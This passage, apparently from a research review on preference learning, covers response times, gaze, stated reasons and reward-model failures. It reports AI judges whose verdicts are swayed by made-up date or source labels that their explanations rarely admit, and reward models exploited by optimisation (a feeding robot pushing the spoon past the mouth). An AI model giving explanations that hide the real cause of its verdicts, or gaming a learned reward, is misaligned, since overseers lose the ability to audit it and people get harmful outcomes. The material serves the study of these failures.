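| 3 | 95% | 0.151 | 6 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 | 12 |

Nearly everyone picks A whether v is 3 or 6, so choices barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. But the mean response time falls by almost half when v rises from 3 to 6.

Response times can also help distinguish a weak preference from a careless decision. Suppose one person has a drift of 1 and boundaries at ±1/2, and another has a drift of 0.5 and boundaries at ±1. Both pick A 73% of the time. The second has a weaker preference but waits for more evidence, so takes four times as long on average (0.924 against 0.231). Choice probabilities depend only on the product of drift and boundary. The ratio of mean choice (coding A as 1 and B as −1) to mean time equals drift divided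 by boundary, so choices and times together determine both drift and boundary.

Choices and response times determine a person's drift and boundary only relative to the noise. Doubling all three leaves the person's choices and response times unchanged. To say that one person's preference is stronger than another's, a researcher therefore has to assume that both people are equally noisy.

The drift also doesn't identify the decision rule. A labeller could have a drift of 1 from weighing accuracy against clarity or from looking only at length, and a strong drift towards long answers could reflect a preference for length or a mistaken belief about what length indicates.

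### Testing the drift-diffusion model

The recovered drift is meaningful only if the model fits. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019; published in PNAS in 2020) shows how to check the fit without assuming that the boundary stays constant. For each pair of options, choices and response times determine only one candidate drift and one candidate boundary.

The drift can be calculated from how lopsided the choices are and how long they take. If a share p of the choices made at time t go to A, the imbalance at that time is (2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p)). The square of the drift is the average imbalance divided by twice the mean time. In the example with v = 1, the imbalance is 0.462 × 1 and twice the mean time is also 0.462, so the formula correctly gives a drift of 1. The boundary at time t is ln(p / (1 − p)) divided by twice the drift, or 1/2 in this example.

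The researcher then calculates the whole distribution of response times that this drift and boundary would produce and compares it with the observed one. If the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain, no drift-diffusion model of this kind fits the pair.

Checking only the averages is a much weaker test. Someone who picked A 73% of the time and almost always took 0.231 units of time to answer would match both averages in the example. But in the model, noisy evidence and a constant boundary make some answers much faster than others, so the full test would reject the model for this person.

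With several pairs, Fudenberg and colleagues add two conditions. The person must use the same boundary for every pair, and the drifts must be additive. If the drift is 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, it must be 2 for A over C. The tallier who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would fail the second condition, because additive drifts must sum to zero around a cycle and three positive drifts can't.

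Researchers often find that correct answers are faster than errors, but the simplest version of the model, with a constant boundary, implies that they take equally long when the drift is the same. Some researchers therefore let the boundary narrow over time, so that people settle for less evidence the longer they deliberate. The evidence at the moment of choice is then no longer always 1/2 in one direction or the other, so the ratio of mean choice to mean time no longer gives 2v. The 2019 draft is theoretical and does not show how often real choices would pass the test.

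### Learning rewards from choices and times

*ResponseRank* (2025) gives developers a reason to care about the strength of preferences as well as their direction, because the size of a utility difference carries information that helps a model generalise. Strength also matters when a developer trains an AI system on reward scores, because whether a gain in accuracy is worth a loss in clarity depends on how big each difference is.

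*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds the drift-diffusion ratio into reward-model training. The method starts with a rough reward model and a rough model of response times, then fits the final reward model with a correction so that small errors in the first two have little effect on the result. The simplest approach, predicting the mean time for each pair and choosing rewards that match the ratio, would let any error in the predicted times distort the rewards directly.

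If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a standard model fitted only to choices also converges on the right rewards, but it needs more data when preferences are strong. Sawarni and colleagues' formulas imply that, for a single pair, adding response times reduces the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by about 15% when v is 1 and by a factor of about 34 when v is 6. The saving is largest where the preferred answer is already obvious, so it could easily go unnoticed in a test that counts correct rankings.

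These figures assume that the timing model is right. Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images, and it outperformed training on choices alone. This is good evidence that the statistical method works, but it doesn't establish that labellers' response times follow the model.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt to a new person without retraining. They use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the person's next choice from examples of earlier ones. They write that this is "fundamentally impossible" from choices alone, even with unlimited data and expressive transformers.

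Their theorem covers only a single-layer transformer with a simplified "linear" form of attention and restricted weights. This model averages the person's choices, each multiplied by the difference in attributes between the options, and then applies a fixed linear transformation to get the weight the person gives each attribute.

An example with a single yes-or-no attribute shows why that fails. People who give the attribute a weight of 1, 2 or 4 have mean choices of 0.462, 0.762 and 0.964 in favour of the option that has it. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the first person's weight, but gives 1.65 instead of 2 for the second and 2.09 instead of 4 for the third. No fixed multiplier works for all three, because the mean choice levels off as the weight grows. The ratio of mean choice to mean time doesn't level off, which is why response times help this design.

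Ordinary logistic regression can recover the three weights from the three mean choices by inverting the curve. So choices can reveal a new person's weights under the Bradley–Terry model, and the theorem is only a reason to give this type of transformer more input or a better design.

### When raters disagree

The case for needing response times is stronger when a dataset pools many people. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 2 units and 40% prefer answer B by 6. The average preference favours B by 1.2 units. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 53% of the pooled choices go to A, so a reward model fitted to them would score A slightly higher, and collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

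*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In the example, those who favour B answer in less than half the time, 0.083 units on average against 0.190 for those who favour A. Dividing the pooled mean choice by the pooled mean time still wrongly puts A ahead, by 0.2, so Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its own response time and then average. With boundaries at ±1/2, a choice after 0.05 units counts as about 8 votes, one after 0.1 units as 3, and one after 0.231 units as 0.4.

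They prove that this is the only smooth weighting that recovers the average whatever the mix of raters. They also show how to estimate the boundary when it is unknown. On simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, the method did about as well as one given the boundary, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data they used.

The main assumption is that all raters share the same boundary. If those who favour B were merely hasty, the method would treat their speed as a sign of strong preference and give their choices too much weight. Echenique and colleagues say that assuming a shared boundary amounts to assuming that everyone has the same level of randomness in the Bradley–Terry model, which developers already do when they pool choices. That is fair, but the assumption matters more here because they present response times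 as a way to compare how much different people care, which choices alone can't show. The comparison is valid only if faster raters have stronger preferences, rather than a general tendency to decide quickly.

### Reading time and distraction

A recorded response time includes everything between the options appearing and the final click. If reading adds 0.231 units to each recorded time in the example with v = 1, the mean time doubles, the ratio falls from 2 to 1, and the preference looks half as strong as it is.

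Reading can take up most of the time when people compare AI answers. Two answers of 200 words each take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so whether the decision itself takes two seconds or four barely changes the total. Because longer answers take longer to read, a model that subtracted the same reading time from every pair would infer weaker preferences between long answers than between short ones, even if the preferences were equally strong. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may depend on the text and show that their method is not very sensitive to small errors in the delay, but differences in reading time could cause errors of a minute or more.

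Distraction and haste both distort response times. A labeller who stops to answer the phone seems almost indifferent, while one who clicks at random to finish early seems to have strong preferences. Random clicking is the worse problem for Echenique and colleagues' method, which gives by far the most weight to the fastest choices. A developer could drop very fast responses, but that would also remove the strong preferences the method relies on.

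Reading time is less of a problem for the condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use for a single pair than for comparisons across pairs, where the text differs. The condition compares response times for choices of A with those for choices of B. The text is the same for both, so adding ten seconds to every response doesn't change their order. But the condition needs repeated choices, and a labeller who sees two answers for the fifth time won't read them the way they did at first.

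Developers could reduce the problem by modelling each labeller's reading speed, or by starting the clock when the labeller finishes reading. Neither fully solves it, because people often make up their minds while they read. A labeller who stops at a serious error in the second sentence responds quickly and has a strong preference, but subtracting the expected reading time for the whole answer could give a negative decision time.

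Response times are easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments that aren't about response times often have time stamps from which researchers can recover them. But according to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

### Where raters look

Eye tracking can show what a labeller was doing while deciding. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 30 people who each made 60 choices, or 1,800 trials in total. In each trial, participants saw a prompt and two AI-generated images, picked the better image without a time limit, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They took 11 seconds on average.

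People picked the image they looked at last 76% of the time. Without that last look, simple classifiers trained on some participants and tested on others correctly predicted 67.6% of choices from the remaining gaze measures, where guessing would get 50%. The gaze differences behind this prediction were consistent but small. People looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13.

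For a developer who already has people's choices, predicting their confidence from gaze could be more useful than predicting the choices, because it could show which labels to trust less. To predict confidence, the classifiers had to separate high-confidence trials from the rest.

| Predictor of confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Number of gaze switches between the images | 66.1% |
| All gaze measures | 62.4% |
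| Response time | 58.1% |
| Always guessing "not high" | 55.0% |

Gaze switches predicted whether people were confident 11 percentage points better than guessing, and response time only 3 points better. The gap was narrower when the two were used to rank a random confident trial against a random uncertain one, which gaze switches did correctly 70% of the time and response time 66%. People also switched more often per second when they were unsure (0.38 times, against 0.31 when they were highly confident), so longer trials alone don't explain the extra switches.

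This is useful evidence that gaze contains information about uncertainty that the choice leaves out. However, the target was people's confidence ratings, which a developer could collect by asking. Confidence is also different from being right or caring a lot.

The study reveals little about decision rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded which image people looked at but didn't analyse which part of it, so they couldn't tell whether someone was checking a distorted hand or admiring the light. A person who compares the images on one attribute at a time and a person who judges each as a whole could look back and forth between the images equally often. The study also links looking at an image to choosing it, but doesn't establish which causes which.

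### Gaze that no rater produced

Some reward models already include gaze, but it is predicted rather than recorded from the people who made the choices. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura et al., 2024) introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model both the text and estimates of how long a typical reader would look at each word. The estimates come from existing models because eye tracking is expensive and most preference datasets lack it. On OASST1, a set of human comparisons, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% in one setting, or about 18 more correct answers on 416 test pairs.

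*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended this system. People take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, especially to its right if they read from left to right. The new model therefore spread each word's predicted looking time over its neighbours, and learned how far to spread it in each direction during training. In one setting, this raised accuracy on OASST1 from 68.4% to 74.7%. Both models used predicted gaze, so the improvement is due to spreading it rather than adding it.

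The study's other results make it doubtful that the reward model improved because it became more like a human reader. With a related base model, spreading the looking times equally in both directions gave 74.2%, against 74.8% for the version that could favour one side. On HelpSteer2, training spread the times further to the left, the opposite of how people read English. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, came on UltraFeedback, where an AI system supplied the ratings, so a better imitation of a human labeller's gaze can't explain that gain.

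Lee and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit arises simply because spreading the predictions dampens their errors. The results also became less dependent on the random starting point of training, as expected if the original system had been reacting to noise. Replacing the predicted gaze with smoothed random numbers would help show how much the gaze itself matters.

Even a large and reliable gain in accuracy would not show whether the model captures how people decide, because the system computes its gaze features from the same text that the reward model reads. Two raters who see the same pair get identical predicted gaze, even if one picks A after checking every claim and the other picks B after a glance. The features can reflect general knowledge about how people read, which may well help to predict choices, but they contain no record of what either rater did.

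Testing whether a model captures how raters decide requires recordings of their own eye movements. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe one such dataset, OASST-ETC, which contains gaze recordings from people evaluating language-model answers one after another. Researchers could use such data to check whether raters looked at a sentence containing an error before they rejected the answer, which predicted gaze cannot show.

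## Whether stated reasons reveal the process

Gaze recordings can show that a rater reread a sentence, but not why. The simplest way to find out is to ask the rater. Some preference datasets already include a written reason with each choice, and some reward models now write out reasons before they give a verdict. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how well people can explain their own choices, and researchers now disagree in much the same way about AI judges.

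### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

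Nisbett and Wilson think that people explaining a choice usually work out a plausible cause, much as a bystander would, rather than remember how they made it. If so, people should overlook real influences that seem implausible and report plausible ones that had no effect. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, and some versions left out a description of a messy crib. Leaving it out didn't detectably change how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had added to the impact. Students who first read a version without it predicted much the same effect. They couldn't have been remembering how the description affected them, so this match is good evidence that both groups were relying on a shared theory.

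These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected errors, although their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. They also expect people's reports to be accurate when an influence is noticeable and plausible. A rater who rejects an answer because of a wrong date may well be right about the cause, but one who favours whichever answer is on the right probably won't mention it. A developer therefore shouldn't treat silence about position or length as evidence that neither had an effect.

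### Speaking during a decision and explaining it afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many inaccurate reports came from asking people for information they had never attended to. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, the small amount of information they are currently attending to. Someone thinking aloud during a task reports this information while attending to it. Someone explaining the task later has to recall it and may guess at what they can't remember.

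How people are asked to report their thinking also affects what the reports reveal. Saying what is already on their minds shouldn't change how people think, even if they have to put an image into words. But asking them to justify each step can change the decision, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. By the time people hear a general question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", they have forgotten most of the individual decisions, and some of the later ones may have become too automatic to leave much to report.

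Ericsson and Simon also explain why some reports deserve more trust than others. If you ask people whether they broke a problem into subgoals, they can say yes without remembering anything. If they immediately name a subgoal that fits the other evidence about how they solved it, the answer is more likely to come from memory. Similarly, a rater who names the claim they checked, and whose eye movements show them rereading it, provides much better evidence than one who agrees that accuracy was important. In the kidney-allocation interviews, participants explained their choices after making them, so their accounts need this kind of support.

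This reply doesn't make the reports about the stockings reliable. Shoppers probably never attended to position, so they wouldn't have mentioned it while choosing either. Both sides agree that people won't report influences they didn't attend to, but they disagree about how much the things people do report reveal about the process. Nisbett and Wilson think that even a correct explanation of a choice comes from a theory about causes, while Ericsson and Simon treat the thoughts people report as indirect evidence of the steps they took.

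Thinking aloud might still change the decision. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assigned 640 people to think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles and 60 to solve them without this instruction. On the same puzzles, those thinking aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a borderline difference (p = 0.067). Those thinking aloud also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. But the same puzzles were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking slowed people down without changing how they reasoned. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. The puzzles have steps that people can easily put into words, so the 2025 result may not apply to a choice between two poems.

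### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when every sign of detection is counted, including those in a later interview. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

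Raters who didn't know which reasons were for swapped faces found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons people gave for faces they had chosen. Some reasons fitted only the face in the person's hand, so they couldn't explain the original choice. Others fitted only the face the person had first chosen, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

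Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the swap with AI answers. Fifty online raters each chose between pairs of answers and then justified some of their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star and, after the swap, praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

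The experiment is weak evidence for Wu's conclusion that the way developers ask for preferences shapes the preferences they collect, though the conclusion may be true. The raters chose before the swap, so their recorded choices would still have been correct. The justification page also showed only one answer, and people might easily forget which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. The experiment is better evidence that a rater can write a convincing reason by looking at the answer on the screen, without remembering why they made their choice. Neither experiment shows that people do this when their memory is good, but a developer couldn't tell from the written reasons whether a rater had done it.

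### When people do know their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. In three of their studies, about 300 people each made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute alone. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and rules that best fitted each person's choices.

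The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted lower accuracy. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their decision rules, although more of them described their rules entirely correctly than would be expected from guessing.

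Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for describing that person's weights and rule accurately. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people know something about their decisions that they didn't learn by watching themselves choose. With the messy crib, by contrast, outsiders' guesses matched people's reports.

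The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues described every option by a list of named attributes, so the likely influences were noticeable and plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson require for accurate reports. A rater comparing two long AI answers has no such list. Morris and colleagues also treated the fitted model as the truth when they scored accuracy, although some rules, such as take-the-best and steeply weighted adding, can predict identical choices. Asking people for their weights therefore seems worthwhile when the attributes are explicit, but their account of the decision rule they used needs more checking.

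### Coding spoken thoughts with language models

Researchers once had to code think-aloud transcripts by hand, which kept most studies small. In a study by Wurgaft and colleagues, a human coder took 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 transcripts, and at that rate would have needed about 816 hours for all 4,947. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74. It agreed with human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The researchers also discarded about a fifth of the recorded trials because people had said nothing relevant.

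*Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* applies this approach to choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Three language models rated whether the participant in each transcript evaluated one option at a time or compared the options by attribute. The ratings were consistent with the differences between people that researchers found by comparing models of each person's choices. They also shifted when researchers told participants to use a particular strategy. This is a useful check on the assumption that speech reflects strategy, although people told to compare attributes might talk about attributes partly because of the instruction.

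*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, a 2025 study of 44,038 risky choices with think-aloud transcripts, found that language models analysing the transcripts predicted choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. But someone thinking aloud may just announce which gamble they are about to take, so good prediction from a transcript is weak evidence that it describes the steps leading to the choice.

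Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used transcripts to search for models instead. For each of 72 people, a language model wrote candidate models of risky choice as short programs, one set from the person's choices alone and another from the choices and the transcript. The researchers tested both sets on ten choices left out of the prompt. Adding the transcript produced a better-fitting program for 59.7% of people and a program with a different kind of structure for 69.4%.

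The improvement in fit was statistically significant, but the change in structure is harder to interpret. A language model might write a different kind of program on a second attempt even with the same information, so the 69.4% should be compared with how often that happens. The most common change was from programs that calculate each gamble's value and then compare the two values, to programs that first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Programs of both kinds can predict the same choices, so the transcripts may have revealed a real difference in how people decide, or may have led the language model to write the same calculation in another way.

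### Matching a judge's reasons to people's

A generative reward model writes an assessment of two answers before choosing one, so a researcher can compare both its reasons and its choices with those of human raters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this comparison into a score called rationale consistency. The work started with 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts choose between AI answers and explain why.

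First, GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each pair into separate, specific criticisms, removing repetition and vague remarks. Wang and colleagues kept pairs with three to seven criticisms, 4.37 on average. The model under test then listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before giving its verdict. Finally, another language model compared the lists and gave each human criticism a score from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (fully matched). A reason from the judge could match only one criticism, so it couldn't earn extra credit by being broad. Rationale consistency is the average, over all pairs, of:

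total match score / number of human criticisms

In one pair, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips that people play in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B, and its reasons matched all of these points except the hashtags, for a score of 3/4. The smaller o3-mini chose B as well but scored zero. It credited B for its formatting and for a heading that labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it did not mention that A's were too long.

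Across the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. Most of the models agreed with the experts' choices roughly 76% to 82% of the time, but their rationale consistency varied much more. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their choice accuracy was similar. Replacing the language model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

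Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe right verdicts with the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide goals its developers wouldn't want. The experiments don't test for hidden goals, and o3-mini could make the mistakes in the example without intending to deceive.

A score of 0.4 means that the judge missed much of what the experts wrote. It doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were wrong, because the judge may have found other real faults. To know how low 0.4 is, we would need the score of another expert who wrote their reasons independently.

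### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. One version received a reward of 1 for choosing the experts' preferred answer and 0 otherwise. The other received:

reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is again 1 or 0. The reason score is higher when the judge puts matching reasons near the top of its list. Suppose there are four human criticisms, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons that match is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reason score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. A judge that reaches the right verdict but gives no matching reasons scores 0.

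The table gives the results. The benchmark figures are for the larger of two models that Wang and colleagues trained.

| Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | Not reported | 84.9% | 87.1% |
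| Accuracy on JudgeBench | Not reported | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like the experts'. The share that cited specific evidence fell from 93.6% to 45.4%, and vaguer reasons, such as one answer being more detailed, took their place. Wang and colleagues think the judge had stopped checking carefully because relying on easier cues earned nearly the same reward. It might instead have kept checking but stopped writing the checks down, since nothing rewarded it for doing so. The lower benchmark scores make the first explanation more likely, at least for part of the decline.

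The gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which are outcome tests, are a reason to collect written explanations even if one cares only about predictions. The judge could have made these gains without learning how the experts decide. A list of faults contains much more information than a single preferred answer, and learning to look for those faults could improve accuracy whatever process the experts used. Rationale consistency also improved much less on creative writing, which was outside the training data, so much of what the judge learned may have been how HelpSteer3's experts write criticism.

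The experts' comments may be justifications, as in the choice-blindness experiments, rather than records of how they decided. GPT-5 was instructed to remove vague and subjective remarks, which would make such justifications look more analytical. If an expert chose an answer simply because they liked how it read, the list would omit that reason. But A's advertisements exceed 100 characters whether or not this fact influenced anyone's choice. Rationale consistency is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a judge finds the faults that experts find. To use it as a test of whether the judge decides the way experts do, we must also assume that those faults caused the experts' choices and that the judge's reasons caused its verdicts.

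### Reasons that leave out the cause

Wang and colleagues also found that a judge rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts inconsistent with them. When they added the scores for the reasons and the verdict instead of multiplying them, the verdict conflicted with the reasons 16.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% under multiplication. Even consistent reasons may not have produced the verdict, because a judge could settle on an answer first and then write reasons to fit it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step explanations can rationalise biased answers.

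In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six AI judges by attaching made-up labels to pairs of answers. In one test, they labeled one answer as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped only the labels. The table shows how much more often five of the judges picked the first answer when it had the newer date, and how often their reasons mentioned the dates.

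| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Dates mentioned | Stories: shift | Dates mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. Labels that attributed answers to a human, an AI system or an unknown source also affected verdicts, but the judges' explanations mentioned those labels at most 2% of the time. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found similar shifts with no acknowledgement. In the stockings experiment, position on the table likewise influenced people's choices without appearing in their stated reasons.

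All six judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these effects may differ in size in current systems. The instructions also asked for a verdict and a "concise justification", and a brief reason can leave out an influence without making anything up. Still, someone who audited these judges by reading their reasons would have missed most of the bias.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gives a formal condition for a faithful explanation. Once we know the features of the texts that determine the verdict, the explanation should tell us nothing more about the verdict:

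P(verdict | features, explanation) = P(verdict | features)

This condition is too weak on its own, because if the features fully determine the verdict, every explanation satisfies it, including a random sentence. The paper's practical test is to change an irrelevant cue, such as a label, and check that neither the verdict nor the explanation changes. A judge that fails is relying on something it shouldn't. Passing shows only that this cue doesn't matter, and the judge's stated reasons might still have nothing to do with its verdict.

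### Changing the attribute that a reason cites

A more direct test is to change what the reason cites. In the advertising example, a researcher could shorten A's advertisements to fit the limit, keep everything else as similar as possible, and ask o3 to judge the pair again repeatedly. Suppose o3 chose B 95% of the time before the edit and 65% afterwards. The length of A's advertisements would then have contributed to the verdict, as o3's reasons implied. If the figure stayed at 95%, length might not have mattered, or the missing name might have been enough on its own to decide the verdict. The researcher could separate these explanations by also testing the long and short versions with the name added.

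It would also help to edit something the judge didn't cite. The experts objected to A's hashtags, which o3 never mentioned. If removing them made o3 rate A more favourably, its stated reasons had left out a real influence and understated how much it had in common with the experts. For o3-mini, the researcher could delete B's heading about the character limit and leave the advertisements alone. If o3-mini then switched to A, its stated reason probably did affect its verdict, even though it was a poor reason. A judge's score for rationale consistency, whether zero or 75%, therefore doesn't show whether its stated reasons played a part in its verdict.

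The same edits can be tested on human raters. Different raters should see each version, because someone who has already judged the original may try to be consistent. If shortening A's advertisements changes the raters' choices about as much as the judge's, both give similar importance to the limit, regardless of the reasons they wrote. This is evidence about which attributes matter to them, but not about the order of the steps they follow in deciding.

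These tests collect only choices, but the stated reasons are still useful because they suggest which of the many possible edits to a pair of answers to try first. The main difficulty is changing one attribute at a time. Cutting an advertisement from 115 characters to 95 might also remove its best joke, and a rater who then liked it less would seem not to care about the character limit.

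## When models that agree on past choices disagree on new ones

Two models can agree on every choice a person has made and still make opposite predictions about the next one. Suppose someone is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. They give each patient 1 point per year of life gained, plus 6 points if the patient has any dependents. A linear model also gives 1 point per year, but 6 points for each dependent. If every past patient had one dependent or none, the two rules give every patient the same score. The linear model would pass any outcome test on such patients, however many comparisons the test included.

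Then a patient arrives who has three dependents:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Person's score | Model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 11 | 23 |

The person picks A, but the model predicts B. If one point equals one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, B's 7-point lead gives it a predicted 99.9% chance of being chosen.

If the person had stated a threshold, as participants did in Keswani and colleagues' interviews, the developer would have known not to add 6 points for each dependent. Gaze probably wouldn't have helped, because under either rule the person has to read the number of dependents, if only to find out whether it is zero. Response times on the old patients wouldn't have helped either, because both rules give the same score differences and so predict the same difficulty. Gaze might reveal the threshold if each dependent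 had a separate box on the screen, since someone who only needed to know whether there were any could stop after opening one.

A vaguer explanation, such as "dependents matter a lot", fits both rules. Even if the person states a clear threshold, the developer should ask them to choose between A and B, since people can be wrong about their own rules.

### Three sources of disagreement

Models that agree on past choices can disagree on new ones for three reasons. New cases may include attribute values that past cases lacked, such as a person having three dependents. Attributes that used to vary together may stop doing so. Or someone may use the model to search for high-scoring options, which tends to turn up ones the model overrates.

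*RRM* (2024) gives an example of attributes that vary together. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Such a model would start to fail once an AI system wrote long answers that were bad, even if none was longer than the answers in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a similar problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right. AI systems trained on the game could learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

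Searching for high scores makes small errors matter. Suppose an AI system writes a terrible answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A reward model gives these answers the highest scores of all, but ranks everything else perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a terrible answer, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. Now a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping a terrible one is:

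1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 10% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000.

The linear kidney model has the same weakness. It gives 37 points to a patient with one year of life to gain and six dependents, while the person gives 7. Dawes showed that linear models are robust on ordinary pairs, but that helps little when a hospital uses the model to pick one recipient from a long list. Patients like this one may be rare, but the hospital would tend to pick them.

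### High accuracy, failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed how badly a reward model can fail after passing an outcome test. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. They used that reward to decide which attempt was better in each of 52,326 comparisons, and fitted a reward model to the results. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

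| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most attempts in the training data approached the patient's mouth from the front, where moving the spoon forward always brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned that further forward was better, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. As in the dependents example, the true and learned rules agree over only part of the range, in this case while the spoon is in front of the mouth.

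The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward, and spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in those data. In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so the failures came from the learned reward, not from poor training of the robots.

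A larger reward model didn't reliably help. In one comparison, the larger model was closer to the true reward on the training cases (a distance of 0.21, against 0.23 for a smaller one) but further from it on the cases that the trained robot reached (0.71 against 0.60). In the scratching task, adding an attribute that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch did help. The reward model already received the raw measurements needed to compute this attribute, but hadn't learned to combine them. A labeller's stated reasons might supply that kind of attribute.

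### Over-optimisation

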